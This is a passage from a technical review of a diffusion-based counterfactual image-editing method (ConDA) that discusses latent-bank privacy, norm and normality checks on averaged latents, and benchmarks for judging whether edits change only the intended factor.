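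Given the coordinates, a generative decoder fills in the missing detail by randomly sampling one latent from those that could plausibly go with them. *Generative Modeling from Black-box Corruptions via Self-Consistent Stochastic Interpolants* (2025) describes a general way to do this, in which a model learns to turn an observation and an independent random draw into a complete example. With Anna and Ben, an ideal sampler would return Anna's latent half the time and Ben's the other half, but never a blend.

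*Resolving Turbulent Magnetohydrodynamics* (2025) uses this idea to restore fine structure in turbulent flows. A neural network first predicts a smooth version of the flow, then a diffusion model conditioned on that prediction adds the missing small-scale features. The diffusion model corrects fine detail much better than large structures, so the smooth prediction has to get the large structures right. A similar decoder for ConDA could sharpen a lifted latent but might not correct one built from the wrong neighbours.

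The method in *Generative Learning of Densities on Manifolds* (2025) also samples with a diffusion model, but it samples new coordinates and then lifts them with double diffusion maps. Each set of coordinates has only one lifted version, so the sampling varies the coordinates but does not restore the detail they omit.

Sampled detail has a higher expected squared error than the mean does, even when it is realistic. In the earlier example with independent detail of variance $\sigma^2$, the mean has an expected error of $\sigma^2$ and a random sample has $2\sigma^2$. PSNR is based on squared error, so a comparison by PSNR alone could favour a blurred latent over a sharp and plausible one. For editing, the sampler would also need the person's identity as an input, or it could return a different person each time.

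### Copying and privacy

A latent bank is nearly a copy of the data. Inverting the DISFA face images and decoding the stored latents reproduces the images with a typical pixel error of about 1 per cent of the full range. Anyone with the bank, the labels and the diffusion model can therefore rebuild the frames, so releasing a bank made from personal images exposes almost as much as releasing the images themselves.

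This matters because access to some of the data is restricted. DISFA's owners provide its face videos only on request. Sandilya and colleagues do not release their patients' brain scans and depression scores, which come from an ongoing trial and are subject to the US health-privacy law HIPAA. In their impact statement, they discuss fake data, manipulation and bias, but not the information that stored latents reveal.

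Edited images can leak personal data too, even if the bank stays private. If the closest stored latent is at a distance of 0.01 and two others are at 0.1, the closest gets 83 per cent of the weight, and the edited face may be almost a copy of a real frame. The risk is greatest for rare states. For example, if only one person in the bank has a very strong smile, edits towards such a smile will mostly use that person's frames. Someone who can query the system repeatedly could find these cases by trying different coordinates.

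Using more neighbours or limiting each person's share would make exact copies less likely, but would also mix subjects more. A learned decoder removes the need to distribute the bank, although it can memorise examples too. Nearest-neighbour lifting makes withdrawn consent simpler to handle, because the operator can delete a person's latents from the bank without retraining the lift. The encoder and diffusion model will still have learned from that person's data.

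A separate bank for each person would prevent mixing and leaks between people. But it would contain no examples of states that the person never showed, which are the states a counterfactual edit needs.

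## Checking that the model can decode the edited latent

ConDA's published algorithm sends the weighted average of the nearest stored latents to the diffusion sampler without checking whether the model can decode it properly. The sampler turns any list of 4,096 numbers into some image, so a bad latent doesn't raise an error. The image may be visibly broken, or it may look convincing but lack the edit, and these failures need different checks.

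### Why noise lies in a thin shell

A diffusion model learns to turn standard Gaussian noise into images, so each of the $D$ numbers in a typical latent comes from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The latent's squared length is a sum of $D$ squares that each average 1, so it is close to $D$, and the length, or norm, is close to $\sqrt{D}$. For ConDA's latents, which have 4,096 numbers, $\sqrt{D}$ is 64.

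The norm also varies very little. Each square has a variance of 2, so the sum, which averages 4,096, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$, or about 91. The norm therefore has a standard deviation of only about 0.71, which hardly changes as $D$ grows. About 99.5 per cent of noise samples with 4,096 numbers have a norm between 62 and 66. Chen, Zhou and colleagues call this region a "thin shell" in *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023).

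The inside of the shell contains almost no samples, even though the Gaussian density is highest at the origin, because its volume is so small. In 4,096 dimensions, a ball of radius 32 has only $2^{-4096}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 64. Bodin and colleagues decoded an all-zero latent with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the image failed even though that latent has a far higher likelihood than any realistic noise sample.

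A model trained on latents from the shell may fail to decode one that lies inside it. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Noise Classifier* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces some of the loss of quality in diffusion models to a denoising network that is inaccurate far from its training inputs. In standard training, the noise level given to the network always matches the amount of noise in the image. A starting latent with a norm of 43 breaks this match, because its entries have a standard deviation of about 0.67 but the sampler treats it as pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any error the network makes changes the input to the next step, which may then be even further from the training data.

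### What averaging does to the norm

ConDA's lifting rule gives weights of 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12 to three neighbours whose distances from the edited point are in the ratio 1:2:5. Let each neighbour have a norm of $\sqrt{D}$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. Since the weights add up to one, the squared norm of the average is about

$$\lVert\hat z\rVert^2 \approx D\Bigl[\sum_i w_i^2+\rho\Bigl(1-\sum_i w_i^2\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

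The squared weights add up to 0.4466. If the neighbours are unrelated, $\rho$ is close to 0 and the norm is $64\sqrt{0.4466}$, or about 43, which is roughly 30 standard deviations below the typical value. If the correlation is 0.9, the norm is about 62, which is low for genuine noise but plausible.

| Correlation between neighbours | Norm of the average | Norm after dividing by $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$ |
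|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8 | 64.0 |
| 0.5 | 54.4 | 81.4 |
| 0.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| 1 | 64.0 | 95.8 |

The norm shrinks more as the number of unrelated neighbours grows. An equal average of ten unrelated neighbours has a norm of 20, while an equal average of ten neighbours with a correlation of 0.9 has a norm of 61.

Averaging can therefore work for nearby video frames even when it would ruin unrelated images, because consecutive frames usually have similar latents, while those of unrelated photographs are close to perpendicular. A bank built from one densely recorded video may cause little trouble, but in a bank that mixes 27 people, paired latents can have almost nothing in common.

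Sandilya and colleagues do not report the norms of their lifted latents or the correlations between neighbours. Their comparison of spherical and linear interpolation in the full latent space gives some indirect evidence, because only spherical interpolation preserves the norm. The two methods scored within 0.05 dB of each other on the fluid images and 0.32 dB on calcium imaging, while spherical interpolation led by 1.15 dB on faces. Highly correlated end points could explain such small gaps, since the two formulas then give almost the same latent.

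They would also make sense if the model tolerates low norms. In *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), linear interpolation between two independent noise vectors produced images that still looked natural, although the norm at the midpoint is about 29 per cent too low. The evidence is a visual comparison for one class-conditional model, but it shows that a low norm is a warning rather than proof of failure, and that each model needs its own test.

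### Rescaling the average

The correction that Bodin and colleagues propose, Latent Optimal Linear combinations (LOL), divides the average by the square root of the summed squared weights:

$$z' = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

If the original latents are independent samples of standard Gaussian noise, $z'$ has exactly the same distribution for any weights. The team proves that no other map with this property moves the latent by a smaller average squared distance. A longer version of the formula handles latents with nonzero mean, and another handles some non-Gaussian distributions.

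The assumption of independence matters for video. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the average has a norm of 62 and needs almost no correction. LOL still divides it by 0.668, which raises its norm to 93 and moves it much further from the shell. With ten equally weighted neighbours at the same correlation, LOL would raise the norm from 61 to 193.

Dividing the average by its actual norm and multiplying by 64 avoids the overshoot. Spherical interpolation also avoids it, because its weights depend on the angle between the two latents. For two latents with a correlation of 0.9, the spherical midpoint has a norm of 64, while LOL's has a norm of 88. But standard spherical interpolation handles only two latents at a time, and a nearest-neighbour lift often averages more.

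Bodin and colleagues tested the correction on photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They chose 50 random images per class and inverted them with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 400 steps and no guidance. They formed 1,250 pairs within classes and generated three intermediate images for each pair. For a harder test, they averaged groups of 3, 5, 10 or 25 latents from one class, which gave 1,250 centroids per method. They used a separate image classifier to check whether each result still showed the right class, and FID to measure realism.

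| Method | Accuracy, pairs | FID, pairs | Accuracy, centroids | FID, centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (plain average) | 3.92% | 199 | 0.286% | 310 |
| Spherical | 64.6% | 42.6 | – | – |
| Average rescaled to the most likely norm | – | – | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Norm-aware optimisation | 62.1% | 46.0 | 44.0% | 93.0 |
| LOL | 67.4% | 38.9 | 46.3% | 87.7 |

The plain averages almost always failed. Norm-aware optimisation, which Samuel and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches numerically for paths along which latents have likely norms. It scored slightly worse than LOL and took 30 seconds per path, compared with LOL's 6 milliseconds.

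For centroids, setting the norm to its most likely value lowers FID from 310 to 88.4, and LOL lowers it only slightly further, to 87.7. This simple rescaling doesn't assume that the latents are independent, and using it to reconstruct video frames would lose little quality. The test images were different photographs of the same kind of object, so their latents were probably close to independent, and LOL's small advantage may not carry over to a bank of consecutive frames.

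Correcting the norm also changes the speed of an edit. In *Principled Interpolation in Normalizing Flows*, Fadel, Mair and colleagues (2020) worked with models that map noise to data through invertible steps. They rescaled each point on a straight line between two latents to a norm interpolated between those of the end points. The faces improved, but the first three images in the sequence looked almost identical, and so did the last three. For two independent latents of equal norm, the rescaled path turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end. Spherical interpolation turns at a constant rate.

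### Small biases that rescaling makes larger

Rescaling also enlarges whatever the averaged latents have in common. In *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) averaged the inverted latents of up to 96 photographs from one class and rescaled each average to the correct norm. The images generated from averages of a few photographs looked good, but those from averages of many degenerated.

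Their explanation splits each latent into a small part $d$, which all the latents share, and independent noise $e_n$. Averaging $N$ latents leaves $d$ unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. Restoring the norm then multiplies everything by about $\sqrt{N}$, so that

$$z' \approx \sqrt{N}\,d + e',$$

where $e'$ has the size of ordinary noise. Take a bias of 0.05 in every one of 4,096 numbers. After averaging 64 latents and rescaling, the bias has grown to about 0.37, even though the norm is exactly 64.

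Landolsi and Kahl found that the average of each channel in the rescaled latents grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. One possible source is the noise schedule, since the last step in Stable Diffusion 1.5 still contains about 7 per cent of the clean code's amplitude. But the failures persisted in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which removes this remnant, and also with 500 inversion steps and no guidance.

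They also offset two channels of the noise in the top quarter of the latent. When they added the same offsets to the clean code instead, only the matching part of the picture changed, and it barely changed until the offsets were large. They concluded that the noise-predicting network is sensitive to unusual statistics in its input, while the image decoder is much less so.

One remedy subtracts each channel's mean from every latent, averages and rescales what remains, and adds back the plain average of the means. This gave much better FID than rescaling alone, although images decoded from averages of many latents still had oversaturated colours and missing detail. The benefit was measurable even where the uncorrected images had no obvious defects.

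The amplification is milder when a few neighbours dominate the weights. For the weights 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, it is at most 1.5. The latents in a video of one face also have much in common because they encode the same face, so their averages need little rescaling. The danger is greatest for an average of many unrelated examples, such as examples from different patients.

### Testing more than the norm

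A latent in which every number equals 1 has a norm of 64, but no noise sample looks like that. Bodin and colleagues decoded constant latents with the most likely norm, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Both models failed on these latents but produced realistic images from noise samples rescaled to the same norm.

Bodin and colleagues therefore recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which treats the $D$ numbers of one latent as $D$ separate draws from a standard Gaussian. The test finds the largest gap between the fraction of the numbers that fall below each value and the fraction expected under that Gaussian. It converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large in genuine noise. They reject a latent when the p-value is below 0.001, which would wrongly reject about one genuine sample in a thousand.

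With 4,096 numbers, that threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.03. The average of three unrelated latents has a norm of 43 and an expected gap of about 0.10, so it fails. The average of three highly correlated latents has a norm of 62 and a gap of about 0.007, so it passes. After LOL's overcorrection, the gap is about 0.09 and the latent fails. The norm check is stricter than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for small errors of scale, since fewer than 1 per cent of genuine samples have a norm as low as 62.2.

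The team compared several tests on constant vectors, evenly spaced values, noise with repeated entries and other latents known to fail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the related Cramér–von Mises test separated every failure case from genuine noise. Shapiro–Wilk, often regarded as one of the most powerful normality tests, passed several failures, and a chi-square test rejected many samples of genuine noise. Likelihood and norm each missed most failures.

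The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores where each number sits in the latent, so it can't detect structure. For example, sorting a noise sample from smallest to largest turns it into a smooth ramp without changing its norm or p-value. Detecting structure requires another measure, such as the correlation between neighbouring positions.

Inverted latents often have such structure, but how much depends heavily on the model. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, divided latents into patches of 8 by 8 positions and averaged the 20 strongest correlations in each. The average was 0.041 for genuine noise and 0.103 for latents from DDIM inversion in a model whose latents have the same 32 × 32 × 4 shape as ConDA's. Inverted latents reached 0.382 in a small model that works directly on pixels, but only 0.045, barely above noise, in a latent model of faces.

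The errors were larger in smooth areas, such as sky, where the inverted noise also varied less. Fluid simulations and brain slices contain large smooth areas, so ConDA's scientific images may be more prone to these errors than its face images.

### Good reconstruction, bad interpolation

A latent can have these defects and still reproduce its own image. Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 ImageNet photographs with different numbers of steps. Latents with very large reconstruction errors usually had p-values of $10^{-50}$ or lower, and both measures improved with more steps. But many latents with small reconstruction errors still had extremely low p-values.

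Interpolating between those latents gave poor images. When the team accepted only pairs with both a low reconstruction error and a p-value above 0.001, they avoided many of the poor intermediate images they had got when filtering by reconstruction error alone. Intermediate latents also tended to have low p-values when their end points did. The correlation between the logarithm of the worse end point's p-value and that of the intermediate latent was 0.66.

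Inversion errors can cancel when the sampler runs back, and single-step inversion is the extreme case. One generation step returns the original photograph exactly, but interpolating between two such latents only overlays one photograph on the other. This failure may not lower classifier accuracy. With single-step latents, LOL's centroids reached a class accuracy of 48.6 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent for proper inversion, but FID worsened from 87.7 to 171.

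Optimising the noise directly has the same effect. *InpaintSLat* (2026) fills in part of a 3D object by adjusting the starting noise until the model reproduces the part that should stay. As the optimisation continued, the preserved part still came out well, but the newly generated part became increasingly distorted. Penalising departures of the noise from a Gaussian's mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis reduced the distortion.

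Much of the damage comes from the first inversion steps, where the image is still nearly clean. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SSI-DM*, attribute it to the score growing in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as the noise level $\sigma$ approaches zero, which amplifies small network errors. They skip that region by adding a little random noise to the image and starting the inversion from there. Staniszewski and colleagues propose nearly the same fix. On 300 bedroom photographs, Min and colleagues' method reduced the correlation between horizontal neighbours in DDIM latents from 0.134 to 0.050, the same as for genuine noise, and the mean squared reconstruction error from 0.177 to 0.006. Interpolated images had an FID close to that of images generated from fresh noise.

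This remedy may improve the latent for each image but make a latent bank worse for averaging. Min and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular noise vectors can generate almost the same image, and that different draws of the added noise lead to such vectors. If an editor used a new draw for every video frame, consecutive frames would have nearly unrelated latents, and averaging three of them would give a norm of about 43 instead of 62. Using the same draw for every frame would probably keep the latents similar, but this would need testing.

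### What ConDA's locality test measures

Sandilya and colleagues tested local stability by displacing coordinates at random. On faces, PSNR fell from 38.24 to 35.51 dB at the largest displacement, 3.0, so the squared pixel error nearly doubled. The lifted latents still did not collapse into washed-out images on average.

The spread between frames, which the average does not show, rose from 0.37 dB with no displacement to 1.27 dB at 0.6 and about 3 dB at 2.4 and beyond. Some edited faces must therefore have stayed close to the reference while others were several decibels worse. A displacement of 3.0 is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not give the distance between a neutral face and a smiling one in the same coordinates.

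The test probably compares each result with the unedited frame, so it also penalises correct edits. A perfect edit that strengthens a smile would score lower than no change, because the mouth and cheeks would no longer match that frame. A slightly blurred copy of the neutral face could also score higher than the correct edit.

The lift seems to have responded to the displacement. The reported RMSE on faces rose from 0 to 10.59, which is too large to be the error between the original and displaced coordinates, because the displacement had length 3.0. The RMSE was more likely computed on the lifted latents or their re-embedded coordinates. In either case, it would show that they moved, but not that they moved in the intended direction.

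The test also uses Stable Diffusion text-to-image generation for comparison. In that case, PSNR fell from 49.88 dB with no displacement to 35.09 dB at a displacement of only 0.5, and SSIM fell from 1.00 to 0.33. The spread of the SSIM values suggests that the change is sudden rather than gradual. At a displacement of 0.3, SSIM had a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.49 for values between 0 and 1 with that mean. That maximum occurs only when every value is 0 or 1, so almost every image must have been either nearly unchanged or completely different.

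A lift that switches from one stored latent to another would produce this pattern, but the paper does not describe this part of the test in enough detail to confirm the cause. Either outcome could look like a good picture, even though it would not be a small edit.

### A routine for checking an edited latent

Inverted latents aren't perfect noise, so each check needs a baseline from the system itself. An editor can get one by running the same checks on the stored latents and on unedited frames that have gone through the whole round trip, then look for edited latents that fall outside the usual range.

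The check that takes the least compute is done before decoding and compares the distance from the edited coordinates to the nearest stored ones with the usual spacing within the bank. In the earlier example with stored points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, a request for 10 is seven spacings from the nearest point, so the lift has no data to support it. The editor should also measure how far the lifted latent has moved from the starting latent. If it has barely moved, the edit may have disappeared, and if its distance to some other stored latent is near zero, the lift has copied another frame.

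The next checks are the norm, the normality test, the correlation between neighbouring positions and the mean of each channel. Genuine noise with 4,096 numbers rarely has a norm outside 62 to 66, but the range of norms in the bank is a better guide to what the model can decode. If the stored neighbours already fail the normality test, the inversion needs fixing before the lift does.

For the last check, the editor decodes the lifted latent, inverts the resulting image, embeds the recovered latent and compares its coordinates with the requested ones. Comparing the latents themselves would be less reliable, because very different latents can give almost the same image. Running an unedited frame through the same loop measures the error the loop itself adds.

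This check can be misleading because ConDA's inversion takes a label, as does its encoder in the published formula. If the editor supplies the target label when embedding the edited image, the coordinates may be close to the requested ones even if the face never changed. Using the original label for both the edited and unedited images avoids this.

| Check | Broken image | Plausible image without the edit |
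|---|---|---|
| Distance from the request to the bank | Often large | Large if the request lies beyond the data, otherwise normal |
| Norm, normality and correlations | Usually unusual | Usually normal |
| Movement from the starting latent | Often large | Small, or no larger than for a weaker edit |
| Coordinates after re-inversion | Unpredictable | Near the starting point or the edge of the data |

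Tests of norm and normality cannot detect a missing edit, because an exact copy of a stored latent passes every such test that the original passes. Off-manifold latents can also decode to images that still look like faces. When Fadel and colleagues interpolated linearly between two celebrity photographs, the norm dropped and the intermediate faces drifted towards the model's "mean face", gaining a mouth and a shiny forehead that neither woman had.

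Checking images one at a time can miss abrupt changes between them. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) follows a smooth spherical path through the noise and measures how irregular the resulting path through the clean codes is. Every point on such a path can have a normal norm while the decoded images still jump from one to the next. To check a traversal, an editor can decode closely spaced points and look for steps where the picture changes much more than usual.

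The repair depends on why the edit failed. If the image is broken, the latent may need rescaling if its norm is low, or the channel correction if it has a shared bias. If the edit is missing because the bank has no examples near the request, rescaling will only make the image cleaner, and the requested edit will still be missing. The bank then needs more examples, or the editor has to make a smaller edit.

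## Testing whether an edit changed the intended factor and nothing else

An evaluator has to measure the decoded image to tell whether the smile grew and the head stayed still, because checks on the latent cannot show this. There is no real image to compare a counterfactual edit with, so researchers in causal modelling test for properties that any correct edit must have.

### Five measurements

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) treats an editing system as a black box $F$ that takes an image $x$, its current factor values $a$ and the desired values $a'$, and returns an edited image $x' = F(x,a,a')$. Three axioms from Judea Pearl's theory of causality constrain $F$. Effectiveness requires the edited image to have the desired values. Composition requires the image to stay the same when $a' = a$. Reversibility requires changing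 the values from $a$ to $a'$ and back to restore the original image. This last axiom holds only if the factors and the unmeasured details can be recovered exactly from the image.

Effectiveness needs an instrument, $m_k$, that reads factor $k$ from an image. Monteiro and colleagues score the distance between the reading and the request. A ratio also shows the direction and size of the effect:

$$R_k = \frac{m_k(x')-m_k(x)}{a'_k-a_k}.$$

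A value of 1 means the factor moved exactly as far as requested, 0 means it did not move, and a negative value means it went the wrong way. For leakage into another factor $j$, let $e_j$ be the value that factor should have after the edit and $s_j$ its standard deviation in real data:

$$L_j = \frac{|m_j(x')-e_j|}{s_j}.$$

Usually $e_j$ is the original value. But some factors should change along with the edited one, since a stronger smile normally raises the cheeks. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, handle this by assuming a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. In their handwritten digits, changing the thickness of the strokes should also change their brightness, but changing the brightness should not affect the thickness. If the graph is wrong, correct edits would count as leakage.

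The error under a null edit, repeated $m$ times, and the error after a reversed edit are

$$N_m = d\bigl(x,\,F^{(m)}(x,a,a)\bigr), \qquad B = d\bigl(x,\,F(x',a',a)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images. Melistas and colleagues found pixel distance uninformative on photographs, so they add LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from each image. They leave out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone consistently. They use FID for the fifth measurement, plausibility.

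ConDA could score perfectly on null edits and reversals even if it edited badly, because it retrieves the stored latent of any frame in its latent bank whose coordinates are unchanged or have returned to their starting point. A meaningful test would remove the frame from the bank and, for reversals, invert and embed the edited image before moving its coordinates back.

### Two invented smile edits

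Suppose an editor wants to raise a face's smile score from 1 to 3 and tries two directions in the same system. The numbers below are invented. Identity similarity compares the edited face with the original using a face-recognition network, and 1 means an exact match.

| Measurement | Before | Should become | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (0–5) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Cheek raising (0–5) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
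| Brow raising (0–5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Head turn (degrees) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Identity similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Pixel error after reversal | – | 0 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Edit B has the better effect ratio, 1.0 against 0.9, but more leakage. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for the facial scores and 8 degrees for the head, B's leakage is 2.0 for the brows and 1.0 for the head, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for A. The reversal error barely distinguishes the two edits, because B's head turns back as the smile fades. A null edit would not distinguish them at all, because it uses neither edit's direction.

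The cheeks show why $e_j$ matters. With an expected value of 1.4, both edits have a cheek leakage of 0.2. If an evaluator instead expected the cheeks to stay at 0.2, the faithful edit's cheek leakage would be 2.2, which is higher than B's score for the brows.

Testing an edit on one face is not enough. Measuring the same factor in two neighbouring real frames shows how much of a small leakage score is measurement noise. Across many faces, the evaluator should average the absolute values of the changes, because left and right head turns would otherwise cancel out.

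### Scores that an unedited image can win

Monteiro and colleagues included two deliberately useless systems in their tests. One returns the input unchanged. The other is a VAE with its encoder removed, so it generates an image from the labels and a random latent without using the input image. The test images were handwritten digits, each in a random colour, and the edit changed the digit. A separate classifier identified the digit in each output.

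| System | Null-edit error | Digit read correctly | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| VAE without encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

An unchanged image gets a perfect score on two of the three measures. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) raises the same objection and concludes that the three measures can show that one model is best only if it leads on all of them. The label-only VAE has the opposite problem, because it writes the requested digit but loses the handwriting. The ordinary VAE loses the handwriting more gradually when the null edit is repeated. After ten rounds, its error had risen from 5.98 to 17.36, close to that of a random digit with the right label.

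Monteiro and colleagues found the same trade-off when editing smiles in CelebA-HQ faces with a model that has 42 latent variables. When the model kept all 42 from the original face, the null-edit error was 3.7 and the edited smiles had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.848. When it kept only 8, the null-edit error rose to 20.9 and F1 rose to 0.933.

Melistas and colleagues added a measure of minimality, which gives a better score to an edited image that has left its old class but stays closer to the original than real images of the new class do. Their results also show that realism alone is not enough to judge an edit. In their harder test on faces, a GAN had the best FID (27.9, against 35.7 for a hierarchical VAE) although it altered people's identity and the background.

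Later work has extended the tests to newer models. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies effectiveness, null edits, realism and minimality to a text-to-image diffusion model. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes stricter versions of the composition test. One checks whether the result depends on the intermediate steps, for example whether changing a smile from 1 to 3 gives the same face as changing it from 1 to 2 and then to 3. Another compares changing two factors one after the other with changing both at once.

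A separate group of benchmarks grew up around sliders, which let a user choose the strength of an edit. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, score a slider's range, its smoothness and how well it preserves everything else. They found that a common measure, the change in an image's similarity to a text prompt, sometimes favoured the visibly worse slider. *SliderEdit++* (2026) measures leakage directly. It moves one slider through $A$ positions and scores how well each image $I_a$ matches the caption for another attribute $j$:

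$$D_{k\to j} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\bigl|s_j(I_a)-\bar s_j\bigr|.$$

The formula can understate sudden leaks because $\bar s_j$ is the average over the slider's own images, not the value for the original. For head turn measured in degrees at 11 positions, it gives 2.2 when the head turns steadily from 0 to 8. It gives only 1.3 when the head jumps to 8 at the first step and stays there, although the head is then further from the original at almost every position.

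*UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) includes the broadest of these tests. The test covers 300 edits that have meaningful intermediate strengths, which excludes edits such as removing an object. Each method renders 11 images per edit. The scores measure whether the edit happened, whether anything else changed, whether the lowest setting returns the input, image quality, whether the edit ever goes backwards, and whether equal steps produce equal visible changes.

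Serrano-Lozano and colleagues say the six measures should be read together, because a method that changes almost nothing can have very even steps. Their results support this. *FlowSlider* (2026) came second of seven methods on the automatic score for evenness, but it got the fewest votes for evenness from human observers. It also had the lowest score for making the requested edit (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.80 for UniSlider) and the highest for changing other things. UniSlider did best overall, but its team designed the benchmark, so independent results would be useful.

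### What a true frame can and cannot settle

When a recording of the edit's target state exists, PSNR and SSIM also cover properties that nobody thought to measure. But PSNR can be higher for no edit than for a good one. Suppose a real smile changes 2 per cent of the pixels by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale and leaves the rest of the face the same. A method that returns the neutral frame unchanged scores 37 dB against the true smiling frame. A method that gets the smile exactly right but adds an error of 0.02 to every pixel, about five grey levels out of 255, scores 34 dB. The PSNR of an edit is therefore hard to interpret without the PSNR of the unedited frame.

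A counterfactual edit can have many correct results. For example, the same person could smile with closed or open lips, and both could count as a 3 for smile intensity. Comparing the edited image with an arbitrarily chosen one of these would penalise an edit that produced the other.

Similarity to the original is informative only in the parts of the image that should stay the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a segmentation model to outline the object to be edited. An edit passes if colour or structure, measured partly with SSIM, changes enough inside the outline and little outside it. If the edit adds a smile and the mouth is outlined, this test would catch a new haircut but miss a mouth that also looks older. It might also reject a good smile because the cheeks moved.

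### Instruments for reading a factor

Simulated data gives the clearest test of an edit because the simulator's operator sets the factors. *Causal-Adapter* uses synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, in which moving the light should change the shadow's length and position in a known way. Two of ConDA's datasets would allow similar tests. Someone could rerun a fluid simulation with the same cylinder and a different Reynolds number, or recompute a patient's electric field at a new coil angle, to get the true counterfactual result. No simulator can provide this for an edit that turns a non-responder into a responder, because a patient's response to treatment is not one of its settings.

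Simulated images can also be too easy a test. Monteiro and colleagues used 3D Shapes, 480,000 rendered images covering every combination of six factors. The labels describe each picture completely, so a model can ignore the input image and still produce the right output. Their VAE's null-edit error was 1.62 after both one round and ten. That stability would be weak evidence that a model could preserve faces, where most of what makes a person recognisable has no label.

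Testing edits on real images usually requires a trained classifier, whose errors affect the score. Melistas and colleagues trained one for each factor and acknowledge that they assume these classifiers work. On faces, every model had an F1 score for baldness between 0.02 and 0.06 when the edit changed age or beard. The researchers attribute this to the small number of bald people in the data. With scores that low, we can't tell whether the edit or the classifier failed.

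Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, now do much of this grading. *UniSlider* shows one the original and edited images, asks whether the edit took place, and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. The team first asked whether the rest of the image was unchanged, but the model answered yes for almost anything, so they asked whether anything else had changed. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) gives the model a checklist of the value each concept should have after one of them changes. This is closer to a leakage test, because each wrong answer shows which concept moved. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead uses an overall quality score from 0 to 10 as its main measure on 600 held-out prompts.

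Any grader should first be tested on images whose answers are known. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, had GPT-4o name the shape and its quadrant in 9,216 rendered pictures before it graded generated images. GPT-4o's F1 scores were 1.0 for shape and 0.95 for quadrant. The researchers left rotation out of the test because models like GPT-4o cannot read a shape's exact angle.

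Plausibility scores can also mislead. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that ordinary FID often misses flaws in edited images because most of each picture still matches the original. It computes FID on small windows and also counts how often a face detector finds no face. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024), some learned image-quality scores were higher for fully synthetic pictures than for real ones. Comparing two sets of real images gives a floor for FID, where lower is better. Using a variant of FID, *Falcon* (2026) reports 6.7 for edited X-ray images, 4.1 for real images compared with other real images, and 32.7 for a crude edit that blanks out the object.

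People can judge changes that no classifier covers, but their answers depend on the question. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues showed 25 observers 881 pairs of sliders and asked which was better overall and which spread the change more evenly. Neither question tests whether anything else changed. In their LatentGandr study, Li and colleagues measured success by distance to the target in StyleGAN2's style space. They report that LatentGandr's images sometimes looked closer to the target even when their measured distance was larger, and show one example. To confirm this, blind raters would have to compare all 90 images from each tool.

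In *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used both an interactive VAE and a static map of the same kind of data. The interactive tool substantially improved their reasoning about counterfactuals, while the static map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. The study measured how well people understood a classifier, not whether the decoded images were faithful. To test faithfulness, raters could score the smile and the head turn separately, without knowing which method made the image or how strong a smile the editor had requested.

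### Grading with the labels that made the coordinates

Suppose every smiling person in the training videos also raises their brows. An encoder trained on the smile labels can then use the brows to place a face in the smiling region, and a classifier trained on the same frames can learn the same shortcut. If both do, an edit that raises the brows and leaves the mouth alone will register as a stronger smile in both. Their agreement isn't independent evidence that the edit changed the smile, because both learned the shortcut from the same flaw in the data.

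ConDA uses the same labels for the coordinates and the sampler, so re-embedding an edited image can show only that the system is consistent with itself. Testing whether a stranger would see a smile in the image requires an independent measure, such as a classifier trained on images of other people or a human coder.

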